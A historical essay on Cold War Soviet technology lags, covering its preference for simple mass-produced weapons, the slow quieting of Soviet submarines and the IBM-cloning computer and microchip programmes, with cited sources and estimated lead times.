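Alexander blames the economy as well as doctrine. Soviet factories were relatively efficient at making simple things in long production runs and inefficient at making complex ones. Planners allocated supplies far in advance, so a designer could not be sure of getting a new component, however much money he had, and it was safer to reuse an old one. Military projects had priority for materials and people but still depended partly on the rest of the economy, and Alexander expected that dependence to grow as weapons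 became more complex.

Some simple designs were plainly responses to technical limits. The first Soviet intercontinental missile used a cluster of 20 rocket motors, partly because its designers had neither materials that could withstand the heat inside a bigger engine nor a way to cool it. The missile was good enough to launch the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957.

The doctrine's age does not help much in deciding whether it came before industrial weakness, because Russia relied on mass armies long before 1917, when its industry was also weak. The T-62's gun is better evidence of a real preference. It had a smooth bore, which Alexander believed no other country would adopt for at least 20 years, and it fired shells at such high velocity that the aiming equipment could be much simpler. The designers took a technical risk to keep the rest of the tank cheap. Soviet designers could evidently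 innovate when they chose to, although the desire for simple aiming equipment may have reflected poor electronics.

By 1983 the preference seemed to be weakening. The National Intelligence Council reported that the Soviet Union was relying somewhat more on technology and less on quantity. The shift was partly involuntary, because higher costs and manufacturing problems were reducing the numbers factories could produce. The T-72 tank, the MiG-31 interceptor, the Backfire bomber and the Typhoon submarine were all in difficulty. Planners could have avoided much of that trouble and kept numbers up by staying with older designs, but they chose weapons that were harder to build.

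Weak industry therefore probably accounts for much of the Soviet preference for mass, mainly because it made complex weapons expensive compared with simple ones. Doctrine then turned a sensible way to save money into a habit, which would have outlasted some of the conditions that produced it. Alexander thought that "necessity and choice are inseparable" in Soviet power, because a country with the Soviet Union's ambitions and economy had to pick a few things to do well.

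## 1958 to 1990: why Soviet submarines stayed noisy and then became quiet

Submarines were one of the areas in which Moscow chose to compete. In 1971 the Soviet navy had about 335 of them, the largest submarine fleet in the world, according to the CIA's *The Soviet Attack Submarine Force* (1971). But its nuclear-powered boats were much louder than American ones, which was a serious weakness because navies find submarines mainly by listening for them. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear submarine in 1958 but did not have one quiet enough to surprise the US Navy until 1978.

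### Where the noise comes from

At low speed, much of a nuclear submarine's noise comes from its machinery. The reactor's heat makes steam, the steam spins a turbine, and reduction gears slow that rotation to suit the propeller. Pumps push coolant through the reactor. All this equipment vibrates, and if it sits directly on the hull, the hull vibrates too and passes the sound into the sea. A diesel submarine is loud only when it runs its engines to recharge its batteries. *The Third Battle* (Cote, 2003), a history from the US Naval War College, points out that early nuclear submarines were loud all the time.

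The propeller also makes noise. If it turns too fast for its depth, bubbles form and collapse around the blades, which engineers call cavitation. Even without bubbles, each blade makes a pulse as it cuts through the disturbed water behind the hull, and the pulses add up to a very low, regular note. Water flowing over the hull is the other main source of noise. According to Miasnikov's *The Future of Russia's Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the power of this flow noise grows with about the sixth power of speed, so doubling a submarine's speed makes it about 64 times as powerful.

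Steady tones are the most dangerous noise a submarine can make. A machine that turns at a constant speed produces sound at fixed frequencies, called tonals. Soviet generators, for example, hummed at 50 hertz (cycles per second) and American ones at 60. A listener who filters out everything except a narrow band around a tonal can hear it at distances where the ocean would drown out the submarine's general noise. In the 1950s the US Navy applied this method to SOSUS, a network of seabed microphones that could, in good conditions, detect a submarine from the other side of an ocean basin.

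Each source of noise has its own remedy. The USS Thresher, which entered service in 1961, carried its engines and gears on a raft, a flexible mount that kept most of their vibration from reaching the hull. The raft made the submarine larger and a few knots slower, and the pipes carrying high-pressure seawater had to flex with it. The USS Tullibee, a smaller submarine of the same period, used an electric motor instead of reduction gears, but could barely reach 20 knots. Precisely cut gears vibrate less as they mesh. Swept-back blades soften a propeller's low note because each blade meets the disturbed water gradually. Going slowly is the simplest way to reduce flow noise.

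Quieting one source of noise achieves little while the others stay loud. Suppose the gears, pumps and propeller each produce the same amount of sound. Silencing the gears removes a third of the total sound, a reduction of less than 2 decibels. A listener using narrow filters may not notice the difference, because the tones from the pumps and propeller are as strong as before.

### What 30 decibels are worth

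Decibels (dB) measure sound on a logarithmic scale, on which a drop of 10 means a tenth of the power and a drop of 30 means a thousandth. To work out how far away a submarine can be heard, Miasnikov (1994), in *Can Russian Strategic Submarines Survive at Sea?*, uses the standard equation for passive sonar, meaning equipment that only listens:

TL = SL − NL + AG − DT

TL is the transmission loss, the amount the sound can fade before the listener loses it. SL is the source level, which is how loud the submarine is one metre away, and NL is the level of background noise. AG is the improvement from using many microphones instead of one, and DT is how far the signal must stand out for the listener to be reasonably sure of it. If the submarine becomes 30 dB quieter and nothing else changes, the sound can fade by 30 dB less before the listener loses it.

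Close to the submarine, sound spreads as a sphere, and the loss at a range of R metres is 20 × log₁₀(R) decibels. A 30 dB cut in noise divides the detection range by 10^(30/20), or about 32. A listener who could once hear the submarine from 32 kilometres away must now come within one kilometre.

Quieting shortens detection range more at long distances, because layers in the ocean trap the sound, which then spreads more like a widening cylinder and fades only half as fast in decibels. If this change happens at 10 kilometres, a listener who can tolerate a loss of 90 dB will hear the submarine at 100 kilometres. Making the submarine 30 dB quieter cuts that range to one kilometre, a hundredfold reduction. Actual ranges also depend on depth, season and the seabed, but quieting plainly hurt long-range systems such as SOSUS the most.

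Navies keep the source levels of their submarines secret. Miasnikov's estimates for Soviet classes, at low speed and for the strongest notes between 5 and 200 hertz, include these:

| Class, by its Western name | In service from | Estimated source level (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel (missile submarine) | 1960 | 140–145 |
| Yankee (missile submarine) | Late 1960s | 135–140 |
| Delta I (missile submarine) | 1973 | 130–135 |
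| Delta IV (missile submarine) | 1980s | 120 |
| Akula (attack submarine) | Mid-1980s | 110 |

The steady decline in noise is partly an assumption, because Miasnikov generally supposed that each new class of missile submarine was 5 dB quieter than the last. The overall drop of 30 to 35 dB between the Hotel and the Akula is more useful than the individual steps.

### The quiet submarines that did not come

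The United States put its first quiet nuclear submarines to sea just as the first Soviet nuclear classes were entering service. In trials in 1960 and 1961, the Tullibee detected other submarines more than 100 miles away by listening alone. American officials did not expect this advantage to last. Robert Morse, the navy's assistant secretary for research, told Congress in 1965 that the quietness came from attention to every piece of machinery and that there was "no real magic" in it. When asked, he said the Soviets would take the same steps. The navy therefore prepared to fight submarines as good as its own.

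Those submarines did not appear for many years. The second generation of Soviet nuclear boats, first deployed in 1968, was still easy to hear, and Cote writes that by some measures the American advantage had grown by the early 1970s. American submarines could follow Soviet ones undetected for long periods. The USS Batfish trailed a Yankee missile submarine in the Atlantic during a mission from March to May 1978. Forecasts that Soviet submarines would become quieter also kept proving wrong. Gerald Cann, another of the navy's assistant secretaries for research, later recalled that its technical experts had staked their reputations on a fundamental improvement in the Delta submarines that went to sea in 1976. When it did not come, he said, "we lost a lot of credibility".

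The Victor III attack submarine, deployed from 1978, was the first Soviet submarine to surprise the Americans by being quieter than they expected, though they did not realize how much quieter until 1981. In 1984 the head of the US Navy, Admiral James Watkins, testified that Victor IIIs were "very hard to find", except with long lines of microphones that ships towed to pick up low tones such as the propeller's. Cote infers that the Soviets had by then reduced the tones from the machinery, probably by mounting it on rafts as the Americans had done on the Thresher. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on American testimony rather than Soviet records.

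The Akula followed in the mid-1980s. Its steady tones no longer rose above its general noise, which was about as low as that of the American Sturgeon class, introduced in 1967, and the early boats of the later Los Angeles class. The newest Los Angeles submarines were quieter than the Akula. Even so, one participant recalled that "the entire Navy had to deploy" to find and track a single Soviet submarine.

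### Speed before silence

There is good evidence that in the 1960s the Soviet navy was more interested in fast submarines than in ones that were hard to detect. Miasnikov says so, relying on an article in a Russian naval journal, and the navy's missions help to explain why. According to the CIA's 1971 history, Soviet submarine building between 1958 and 1966 concentrated on sinking American aircraft carriers before they could launch their aircraft. Carriers are fast, and the American experience showed that making a submarine quieter also made it slower. The Victor, predecessor of the quieter Victor III, could reach about 32 knots, and the CIA called it the fastest operational submarine in the world.

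The Alfa took this preference to an extreme. The first one, launched in Leningrad in April 1969, had a titanium hull and a reactor cooled by molten lead and bismuth, and it could travel at 41 knots. In port it needed a constant supply of steam from shore to keep the coolant from solidifying. The navy put only six into service. The Alfa shows that the Soviet Union could build advanced submarines and was spending some of its best engineering on speed. It is weaker evidence that Soviet industry could have built a quiet submarine at the same time, because quietness requires thousands of ordinary parts that are all made well, while a few ambitious components can make a submarine fast.

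The Soviet Union also made its missile submarines safer without making them much quieter. The Yankee had to pass American listening barriers before its missiles could reach the United States. By 1975 the Soviet navy had moved some of its best attack submarines from the Mediterranean to the western Atlantic, perhaps to protect the Yankees there. The Delta, which entered service in 1973, carried missiles with ranges of 3,500 to nearly 5,000 miles and could fire them from waters near the Soviet coast. If the purpose was to keep the missiles safe, their longer range could largely substitute for a quieter hull. Like most countermeasures, the Delta is consistent with both explanations, since it would have appealed equally to a navy whether it did not care about quieting or could not achieve it.

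How much the noise mattered depended on where the submarines were meant to fight. Cote treats the undersea competition as a third Battle of the Atlantic, after those of the two world wars. Haas (2020) argues in *Red Perimeter Defeated* that this comparison is useful for only part of the Cold War. American microphones in the Atlantic would have been less of a threat to a fleet that stayed near home to defend the Soviet coast than to one trying to break through to attack shipping. The Soviet Union was also a land power that kept most of its nuclear weapons ashore. Cote suggests this held back spending on missile submarines, which remained louder than the quietest attack submarines into the 1980s and beyond.

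Staying near home became less safe for the Deltas in the late 1970s, when the US Navy began planning to send attack submarines into Soviet coastal waters to hunt them. The plan made quieting more valuable to Moscow. It probably came too late to prompt the Victor III, but it would have strengthened the case for the Akula.

### How much Moscow knew

Another possible reason for the delay is that Soviet leaders did not realise how easily the Americans could hear their submarines. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold secrets to Soviet intelligence from 1967 until his arrest in 1985. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) reports that Moscow learned from Walker's spy ring that the Americans were tracking Soviet submarines by their propeller noise, and then looked for machines that could make quieter propellers.

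The US Navy had tried hard to keep this secret. It restricted SOSUS information even within its own forces. When its crews followed up a SOSUS contact on a Soviet submarine, they only listened, because sending out sonar pulses would have revealed them. They often practised on trawlers, which sounded much like a diesel submarine recharging its batteries.

But the Soviets must have known something about the problem. Anyone who read Morse's 1965 testimony could have learned that American submarines were much quieter and that their builders thought this important. By 1971 the CIA had noticed some progress in quieting the Victor, and the Soviet navy had expressed interest in faster, quieter and deeper-diving submarines. The navy therefore knew by then that quietness was worth having, though it may not have known how large the gap was.

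A navy also has to hear its own submarines well to make them quieter. Morse doubted that the Americans would have progressed as they did without good measurements. SOSUS often picked up unwanted tones from American boats, and engineers discovered an unexpected one from the Thresher's propeller through this kind of work. If Soviet listening equipment was worse, Soviet engineers would have had fewer such warnings, and spending more on quieting would not have shown them which parts to fix.

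Some writers date a change in Soviet priorities to the mid-1970s. Rule (2013), in *The BELUGA Class Soviet SS and the Walker Spy Ring Impact*, a short article on a message board, quotes a website about Soviet ships on a planned submarine called Project 696. According to the website, the designers had finished their work by 1975, but the navy then cancelled the submarine because a new doctrine gave quietness more priority relative to speed. Rule sees Walker's influence in this. The website does not mention Walker, and its unsourced claim is weak evidence for a change in doctrine. If the doctrine did change, construction did not switch entirely to quiet submarines. The CIA's *Soviet Submarine Construction Program During 1982* lists both the quiet Victor III and the fast Alfa as still under construction that year.

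### Why quieting was difficult

Miasnikov blames the navy's preferences for the lag of the 1960s, but he thinks the main reason Soviet submarines lagged was inferior manufacturing. His best example is the main gears between the turbine and the propeller. According to specialists he cites, cutting the teeth to within 0.01 millimetres instead of 0.1 reduced a submarine's noise by 30 to 40 dB. That is about the estimated difference between the Hotel and the Akula, so the figure probably applies to the gears alone. A whole submarine would become that much quieter only if its pumps, propeller and other machinery also improved.

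Miasnikov dates the tenfold improvement in the precision of Soviet gears, shafts and propellers to the 1980s, after the Victor III had appeared. The Victor III could still have been much quieter than earlier submarines if it had rafts, which muffle the noise of imprecise gears. Rafts may have let Soviet builders make this first large gain before their factories could produce the parts needed for the next one.

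Even the Americans found consistent quality hard to achieve. The USS Gurnard, a Sturgeon-class submarine built at the Mare Island shipyard in California in the 1960s, was surprisingly noisy. The noise came from many small imperfections in parts from outside suppliers, which the yard had not checked carefully enough. Investigators found nothing wrong with the design. The navy responded with strict and costly inspections at the yards and their subcontractors. The Soviet navy had more trouble imposing such standards, Cote writes, because its shipyards belonged to separate and powerful ministries. This obstacle was more institutional than technological, but the Gurnard shows that quiet submarines were difficult for any institution to build.

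Soviet missile submarines also had two reactors and two propeller shafts, while American ones had one of each. The duplication made them more reliable, which mattered because the first Soviet nuclear submarines broke down so often that surface ships stayed close to them on early voyages. But a second set of similar machinery doubles the sound power, adding about 3 dB, and requires a larger hull. Heavy missiles enlarged the hull further. Each missile on the giant Typhoon submarine weighed 90 tonnes, compared with 57 for the American Trident II. Soviet designers accepted more noise to gain reliability, but they might not have had to if their reactors had been better.

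### The machines from Japan and Norway

The best-known explanation for the quieter Soviet submarines is that Moscow bought foreign machines to make their propellers. Wrubel reports that early in 1980 a Soviet trade organisation approached a small Japanese trading firm, which put it in touch with Toshiba Machine. Under contracts signed in 1981, Toshiba Machine supplied four computer-controlled milling machines for shaping large propellers, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the computers to run them. The two-storey machines could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once. Western export rules banned selling the Soviet Union machines with three or more independent axes, so the companies told their governments that these had only two.

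King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) gives dates for the deliveries, which make it possible to check what the machines could have contributed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1978 | First Victor III deployed |
| 1981 | Contracts for four nine-axis machines and their controllers |
| April 1983 | Further purchase of four five-axis machines |
| December 1983 | Two nine-axis machines installed in Leningrad |
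| Late 1984 | All the five-axis machines operating in Leningrad |
| Mid-1980s | First Akula deployed |

The imported machines cannot explain why the Victor III was quieter. It went to sea three years before the contracts and five years before the first two machines were in place, and its main improvement was in its machinery, not its propeller. The imported machines arrived just in time to have cut propellers for the first Akulas, and Cote believes they did. But by then designers must already have settled how the Akula's machinery would sit in the hull. The imported machines probably sped up or improved the last stage of Soviet quieting, but the Akulas would have been much quieter than their predecessors without them.

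Critics at the time claimed far more. King's College London repeats an allegation that the sale made Soviet submarines 20 times quieter. If that refers to sound power, it is a reduction of 13 dB, which would cut the detection range to a little under a quarter, assuming spherical spreading. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a range to be of much use. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an account by a CIA analyst who worked on the affair, reports that many US defence officials used and leaked the agency's information to argue for much more spending on submarines, so they had a reason to make the harm sound large.

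The purchase is better evidence on the wider question than on the Akula's propeller. It shows that by 1980 Moscow was trying to make quieter submarines and was willing to spend $17.4 million on the nine-axis machines alone. It also suggests that Soviet industry could not make equally good machines, or not soon enough. The Tu-4's builders had bought tyres abroad for much the same reason, but the machine tools supplied a missing manufacturing skill rather than a single part.

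### How long it took

Nobody has established when the Soviet Union began a serious quieting programme, so the start delay and effort time can only be given as ranges. The Victor III limits how late the programme could have started. russianships.info's *Project 671*, a list of the original Victor submarines, shows that the first took four and a half years from the start of construction to commissioning, while some later ones took about two. Construction of the first Victor III must therefore have begun by about 1976, and its design would have been under way before that. The evidence supports a start no earlier than about 1967, when Walker began spying.

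| Assumed start of serious Soviet work | Start delay after the Thresher (1961) | Effort time to the Victor III (1978) | Effort time to the Akula (about 1985) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 6 years | 11 years | 18 years |
| 1971 | 10 years | 7 years | 14 years |
| 1975 | 14 years | 3 years | 10 years |

The Soviet Union seems most likely to have started work on quieting in the early 1970s. That date fits the CIA's report of modest progress and growing interest in 1971, and it leaves enough time to design the Victor III. If so, the Soviet Union waited about ten years to begin. About seven years after starting, it produced a submarine with the Thresher's kind of quieting, and about 14 years after starting, it reached the Sturgeon's level. Measured from the Thresher, the total lead was 17 years if it ended with the Victor III and 24 if it ended with the Akula. Measured from the Sturgeon of 1967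 to the Akula, it was 18 years.

In 1956 a US Navy study called Project Nobska recommended an experimental submarine that would put quietness before everything else. The Thresher entered service five years later and the Sturgeon 11 years after the study. The Soviet programme probably took somewhat longer than the American one, even though its engineers knew that quiet submarines were possible and had help from spies and foreign machines. This suggests that copying the technology was difficult but not impossible.

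The ten-year delay in starting is harder to interpret. Much of it probably reflects the navy's preference for speed, so quieting supports the choice explanation more than the length of the effort alone would suggest. Some of it may reflect ignorance of how well the Americans could hear Soviet submarines. And if Soviet officers expected their factories to struggle with precise gears, the difficulty of quieting would have made speed more attractive to them.

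The American lead also lasted longer over the Soviet fleet as a whole than over its best submarines. Replacing hundreds of submarines takes many years, and the Akula was much quieter than most of the boats it served alongside. In the late 1980s, the newest American submarines still had a significant advantage over most Soviet missile submarines.

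## 1967 to 1991: computers and microchips, where the Soviet Union tried and still lagged

The idea that rivals chose not to compete explains the American lead in computers less well than any other large American lead. The Soviet government started copying the leading American computer within about three years of its announcement, assigned hundreds of thousands of people to the work and ran a worldwide espionage and smuggling operation to help them. Soviet computers were still years behind American ones at the end of the 1980s.

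### The decision to clone IBM's machines

In 1964 the American company IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet computers came from more than 30 plants and shared no common standards, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, by Przhijalkovskiy, a former chief designer. The BESM-6, the most advanced of them, handled data in units of six bits and the Minsk-32 in units of seven, while the System/360 used units of eight. The state plan for 1966 therefore ordered a project for a compatible Soviet family, with speeds from 10,000 to 1 million operations per second.

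In January 1967 a government commission recommended that the new family of computers adopt IBM's architecture, meaning the instructions and data formats that programs depend on. Soviet engineers would design their own circuits, but the computers would run programs written for IBM's machines. The main attraction was the software. A. A. Dorodnitsyn, the mathematician who headed the commission, told officials in 1969 that Soviet software as a whole was at about the American level of 1960. V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, writes in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that nobody in the country was seriously trying to write the operating systems and other basic software that a modern computer needed.

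Malinovsky (2010), himself a computer designer, argues in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* that the decision to copy IBM was a disaster. By his account, only Viktor Glushkov, head of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, opposed it at the January meeting. That October, Glushkov and Bashir Rameev, who designed the Ural computers, wrote to the ministry in charge. They warned that copying IBM meant building the computers of the 1970s to the standards of the early 1960s, and that it would waste what Soviet designers had learned.

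By 1969 Rameev and a deputy minister, M. K. Sulim, who opposed the IBM plan, wanted to work instead with the British company ICL, whose System 4 closely resembled the System/360. ICL offered full documentation and help from its specialists. IBM could offer neither, because the United States had banned computer sales to the Soviet Union.

The minister for the radio industry, Valery Kalmykov, decided between IBM and ICL at a meeting on 18 December 1969, at which Rameev took notes. Sulim said that mastering IBM's operating system would take 2,200 person-years, or about three years' work for the 700 people he thought it needed. Dorodnitsyn expected at least four years. Sergei Lebedev, the designer of the BESM-6, argued that IBM's architecture did not suit very large machines. In favor of IBM, the project's chief designer, S. A. Krutovskikh, warned that switching to ICL would delay the project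 by one and a half to two years, and that East Germany had already gone too far with its own IBM copy to start again. Kalmykov agreed that ICL offered the greater long-term advantage, but he stayed with IBM. Sulim and Rameev then left the project.

Malinovsky presents this as bureaucrats overruling the country's best designers. Levin replies that the choice of prototype mattered little because the British and American systems were so alike. Levin had a project to defend, but he is right that both sides were by then proposing to start from a foreign machine. The two sides disagreed mostly about how much help the foreign company would give.

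### How the clones compared

The Soviet Union built the new computers with five East European allies and called them the ES series, for "Unified System". One official told the press that the project involved 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 technicians and workers at 70 plants. The developers had little access to the IBM machines they were copying. Kuzminskiy writes in a Russian-language paper that Soviet organisations failed to get a licence for IBM's operating system in 1967. Levin recalls in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* that programmers had to travel to East Germany in 1970 to use an IBM computer. The project's own first System/360, bought second-hand, started work only in 1971.

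The first System/360s were delivered in 1965 and the first clone, the ES-1020, passed its tests in 1971, so the lead on the original design was about six years. If the effort began with the commission's decision in 1967, the start delay was about two years and the effort took about four. But the effort may have begun earlier. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, says that a senior Soviet scientific official leaked a decision to imitate the System/360 around 1964. That would remove the start delay and lengthen the effort to about seven years, though no other account describes a funded programme before 1966.

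The ES-1020 was also the slowest of the family, at about 20,000 operations per second. The ES-1050, finished in 1973, reached 450,000, roughly the speed of the BESM-6, which the state had accepted in 1967. So the clones at first gave Soviet users better software but no more speed. IBM had meanwhile moved on to its next family, the System/370.

Malinovsky reproduces Rameev's later comparison of ES models with the IBM machines nearest to them in nominal speed:

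| ES model | First produced | Nearest IBM model | First produced | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1022 | 1974 | 360/50 | 1965 | 9 |
| ES-1033 | 1975 | 370/145 | 1971 | 4 |
| ES-1035 | 1977 | 370/138 | 1976 | 1 |
| ES-1060 | 1977 | 370/158 | 1973 | 4 |
| ES-1055 | 1978 | 370/155 | 1971 | 7 |
| ES-1045 | 1979 | 3031 | 1978 | 1 |
| ES-1061 | 1980 | 370/158 | 1973 | 7 |
| ES-1036 | 1983 | 370/148 | 1977 | 6 |
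| ES-1046 | 1984 | 3031 | 1978 | 6 |
| ES-1066 | 1984 | 3033 | 1980 | 4 |

The gap averaged about five years, and it did not shrink. It was a little over four years for models of the 1970s and almost six for those of the 1980s. The one-year gaps are probably misleading, because IBM sold slow and fast machines at the same time, so a Soviet computer could match a new IBM model that was no faster than an older one.

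The computers in use in the Soviet Union were further behind than its newest models. At the start of 1989 the country had about 13,600 general-purpose computers, and a quarter of them were ES-1022s, equivalent to an IBM machine of 1965.

Levin defends the programme but admits that the computers were unreliable and that the factories and design institutes coordinated their work badly. The faster models came late. Designers postponed the ES-1060 to the second stage because they were short of people and money. Systems that let many users work at terminals became common only in 1985–87, just as personal computers were making them less important.

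### Why copying chips did not close the gap

A computer's speed and reliability depend heavily on its integrated circuits, or chips, which put many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. Two American inventors made the first chips in 1958. Soviet leaders took chips seriously from early on. In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, approved a centre for microelectronics at Zelenograd, near Moscow, which employed 12,800 people by 1971.

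Much of the Soviet effort went into copying. In Chris Miller's history *Chip War*, quoted in CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Soviet engineer Boris Malin returns from a year of study in Pennsylvania with an early Texas Instruments chip. Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of microelectronics, looks at it through a microscope and orders his engineers to copy it exactly within three months.

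An engineer can see the pattern of circuits in a finished chip but can learn much less from it about how to make one. A manufacturer has to grow very pure silicon crystals, print patterns on thin slices in exactly the right position and heat the slices in furnaces to add tiny amounts of other elements. Small errors at any step ruin some of the chips, and the share that works is called the yield. If one plant has a yield of 50 per cent and another 10 per cent, the second must process five times as many slices to make the same number of good chips, even if it has copied the design perfectly.

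Malashevich and Malashevich write in *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics* that exact copies of foreign chips were impossible because Soviet materials, processes and equipment were different. Zelenograd's engineers knew this, and they sometimes made a chip that did the same job in a different way and sometimes designed their own.

Soviet chipmakers often matched new American chips quickly. Intel produced a memory chip holding about 4,000 bits in 1974, and the Zelenograd firm Angstrem followed in 1975. Angstrem was about a year behind with the 16,000-bit chip, and the two firms brought out 64,000-bit chips at almost the same time in 1979. Malashevich and Malashevich, who are insiders writing about their own industry, put Zelenograd's lag in design at no more than three years between 1964 and 1980. But bringing out a chip is much easier than making millions of them, and they say that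 Soviet output was far behind because the country could not afford enough factories. Zelenograd's experimental plants had to take on mass production, which left them less room to test new processes, and from about 1980 the lag grew.

Those memory chips also show why a delay in production mattered so much. The capacity of Intel's chips rose 16-fold in five years, doubling every 15 months. At that rate, a copier that needs four years to get each chip into mass production will always be making chips with about a ninth of the capacity of the leader's newest. Even if it copies every generation perfectly, it can't catch up unless it gets faster at copying.

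Copying was getting slower. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) reports that the Soviet version of Intel's 8080A processor even reproduced some of the American part number. To copy newer chips, engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, work out how they fitted together and then master more complicated manufacturing.

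### Buying and stealing the means of production

The Soviet government understood that it needed more than samples. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, it acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. In two consecutive years it obtained 54 machines for growing crystals and 163 furnaces. It bought hundreds of tons of pure silicon before Western governments restricted its sale in 1980, then got more through middlemen. Western traders arranged or assisted most of the illegal purchases, using false licences and dummy companies to get around export controls. Some acted on their own initiative, while others had help from Soviet trade officials and intelligence officers.

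A separate programme collected documents and single examples of equipment for weapons designers. The Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons development, gathered requests from 12 industries and passed them to the KGB (the main Soviet intelligence service), military intelligence and other agencies. In the mid-1970s, for example, the radio ministry asked for technical documents on several models of the IBM System/370. The commission set aside about half a billion roubles a year, equivalent to $1.4 billion, to pay for what the agencies found. Between 1976 and 1980 the agencies delivered more than 30,000 pieces of hardware and 400,000 documents. The electronics industry received more hardware than any other industry.

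Western governments learned most of this from Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated the technology that Soviet spies brought home. French intelligence called him "Farewell". Weiss writes in *The Farewell Dossier* that Vetrov photographed and handed over 4,000 KGB documents. French President François Mitterrand told President Ronald Reagan about him in July 1981. The documents named more than 200 officers of Line X, the KGB branch that collected technology abroad, and listed the technology it still wanted.

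Weiss says Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requests, while the Office of the Secretary of Defense says collectors met about a third of all requests each year. The figures may be compatible, because unmet requests stayed on the list. If each request had a one-in-three chance of being met every year, about 70 per cent would have been met within three years.

Weiss worked on Reagan's National Security Council staff and proposed using the list for sabotage. The CIA then fed Line X altered products that would work at first and fail later, and some of the altered chips ended up in Soviet military equipment. Weiss calls the operation a great success, but he isn't neutral, since it was his idea. The sabotage began no earlier than 1982, so it cannot explain why Soviet computing was already so far behind. Expelling or exposing about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources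 probably did more harm, since it shut down Line X's work in Europe.

Buying equipment seems to have helped more than copying chips did. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that the West's lead in microelectronics fell from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985, and credited much of the fall to equipment purchases. The Pentagon was arguing for tighter export controls when it published those figures, so it had a reason to make the purchases look effective. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the Zelenograd engineers' view that the lag grew after 1980. Even by the Pentagon's estimate, the Soviet Union was about five years behind after a decade of stealing, smuggling and building factories.

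### The lag in 1983 and the lag in weapons

In 1983, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union was five to 15 years behind in computing. The National Intelligence Council reported that the agencies expected the lag to hold back Soviet missile defence, anti-submarine warfare, aircraft and the command of forces. At its worst, the lag was three times the average for Soviet military technology, even though computing was one of the fields in which Moscow had worked hardest to obtain Western help.

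The Soviet Union put computer technology into weapons more quickly than the United States did, which made up for about six years of this lag on average. American weapons often went into service with computers that were already old. The benefit was probably uneven, because the longest lags may have been in kinds of computer that the Soviet Union could not field at all.

This speed is further evidence that Soviet planners wanted computers in their weapons. It also means that the American advantage in war was smaller than the American lead in the laboratory.

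### Whether copying was the mistake

Malinovsky argues that the Soviet Union gave up a chance to do better on its own. His best example is Rameev's Ural family. Its designers set out the idea of compatible machines of different speeds a year and a half before IBM published its plans, he writes, and the family was in production by the mid-1960s. In 1983, the US intelligence agencies made the related judgment that heavy use of Western designs would keep the Soviet Union inferior and dependent. The Soviet Union could not overtake its rivals by waiting for their finished products before starting its own.

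The native designs were less promising than Malinovsky suggests. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, the Ural models were only partly compatible with one another, and the fastest performed 100,000 operations per second. The native designers also disagreed about what to build. In 1967 comments for Levin, Lebedev saw no advantage in making small and large computers run the same programs, which was the main idea behind both the Ural and the System/360. Any native family would also have needed a lot of new software, which the IBM plan was meant to avoid.

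Native computers would have come from the same factories, and the institutions that later hampered the clones had already held back one original design. In the late 1950s, engineers at Moscow University designed the Setun, a small computer that counted in threes instead of twos. It was cheap and reliable, and foreign customers tried to order it. But the low price gave managers at the factory in Kazan little reason to keep making it. The factory tried to avoid production, built only 15 to 20 a year and stopped after about 50.

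Other companies copied IBM's architecture successfully, so the architecture itself was not a dead end. Kuzminskiy notes that Amdahl, an American company, built computers that used the same instructions, and that Amdahl and the Japanese companies Fujitsu and Hitachi later obtained the licence for IBM's operating system that the Soviet Union had failed to get. These companies could deal with IBM openly and buy the best components and equipment, while Soviet engineers worked from incomplete documents behind an embargo. Rameev and Sulim had the stronger case on this point in 1969, because ICL would have given the Soviet Union some of the help it lacked, though ICL itself later fell further behind IBM.

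The Soviet Union also kept designing some computers of its own. In the 1980s Lebedev's institute completed the Elbrus-1 and Elbrus-2, which Malinovsky calls supercomputers. Yet Roald Sagdeev, who had been Gorbachev's science adviser, later put the overall lag in computers and microelectronics at 15 years and said its most striking sign was the lack of a domestically made supercomputer. He evidently did not consider the Elbrus machines good enough to qualify. They give little reason to expect that a native programme would have closed the gap if it had received the money that went to the ES series, though they are not a fair test of that.

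### Wanting computers and paying for them

The Soviet Union was trying to compete, even if another plan would have served it better. It illegally bought thousands of machines and assigned 300,000 people to a project. It remained interested after its method produced disappointing results. In 1987 the CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* reported that Gorbachev had named microelectronics and computers among the technologies that were to revive the Soviet economy.

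Demand for computers was weaker below the leadership. Levin recalls that in the mid-1960s few organisations, if any, could name a problem that urgently needed one. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* lists other obstacles, including officials who feared that widespread computers would weaken their control of information, disputes between ministries, and very poor customer service. The leadership had chosen to compete in computing, but for other reasons it had also chosen to keep a political and economic system in which ordinary users had little influence over what factories made.

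This mattered because the cost of each chip falls as a factory makes more of them. Miller told Big Think that American firms had suppliers and cheap labour abroad, and a vast civilian market that paid for more research. The Soviet Union had none of these. Its armed forces could insist on good chips but could not buy enough to support an industry like America's. According to Przhijalkovskiy, they took no more than a fifth of the ES computers, even though the whole series had been designed to military standards, which raised the cost for everyone else.

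The shortage of factories is the best remaining evidence that the Soviet lag reflected a choice not to compete, since the leadership could have moved more money from tanks or missiles to chip plants. That might have raised output considerably, but it would not have supplied the equipment that Soviet industry could not make or given Soviet firms free access to foreign suppliers.

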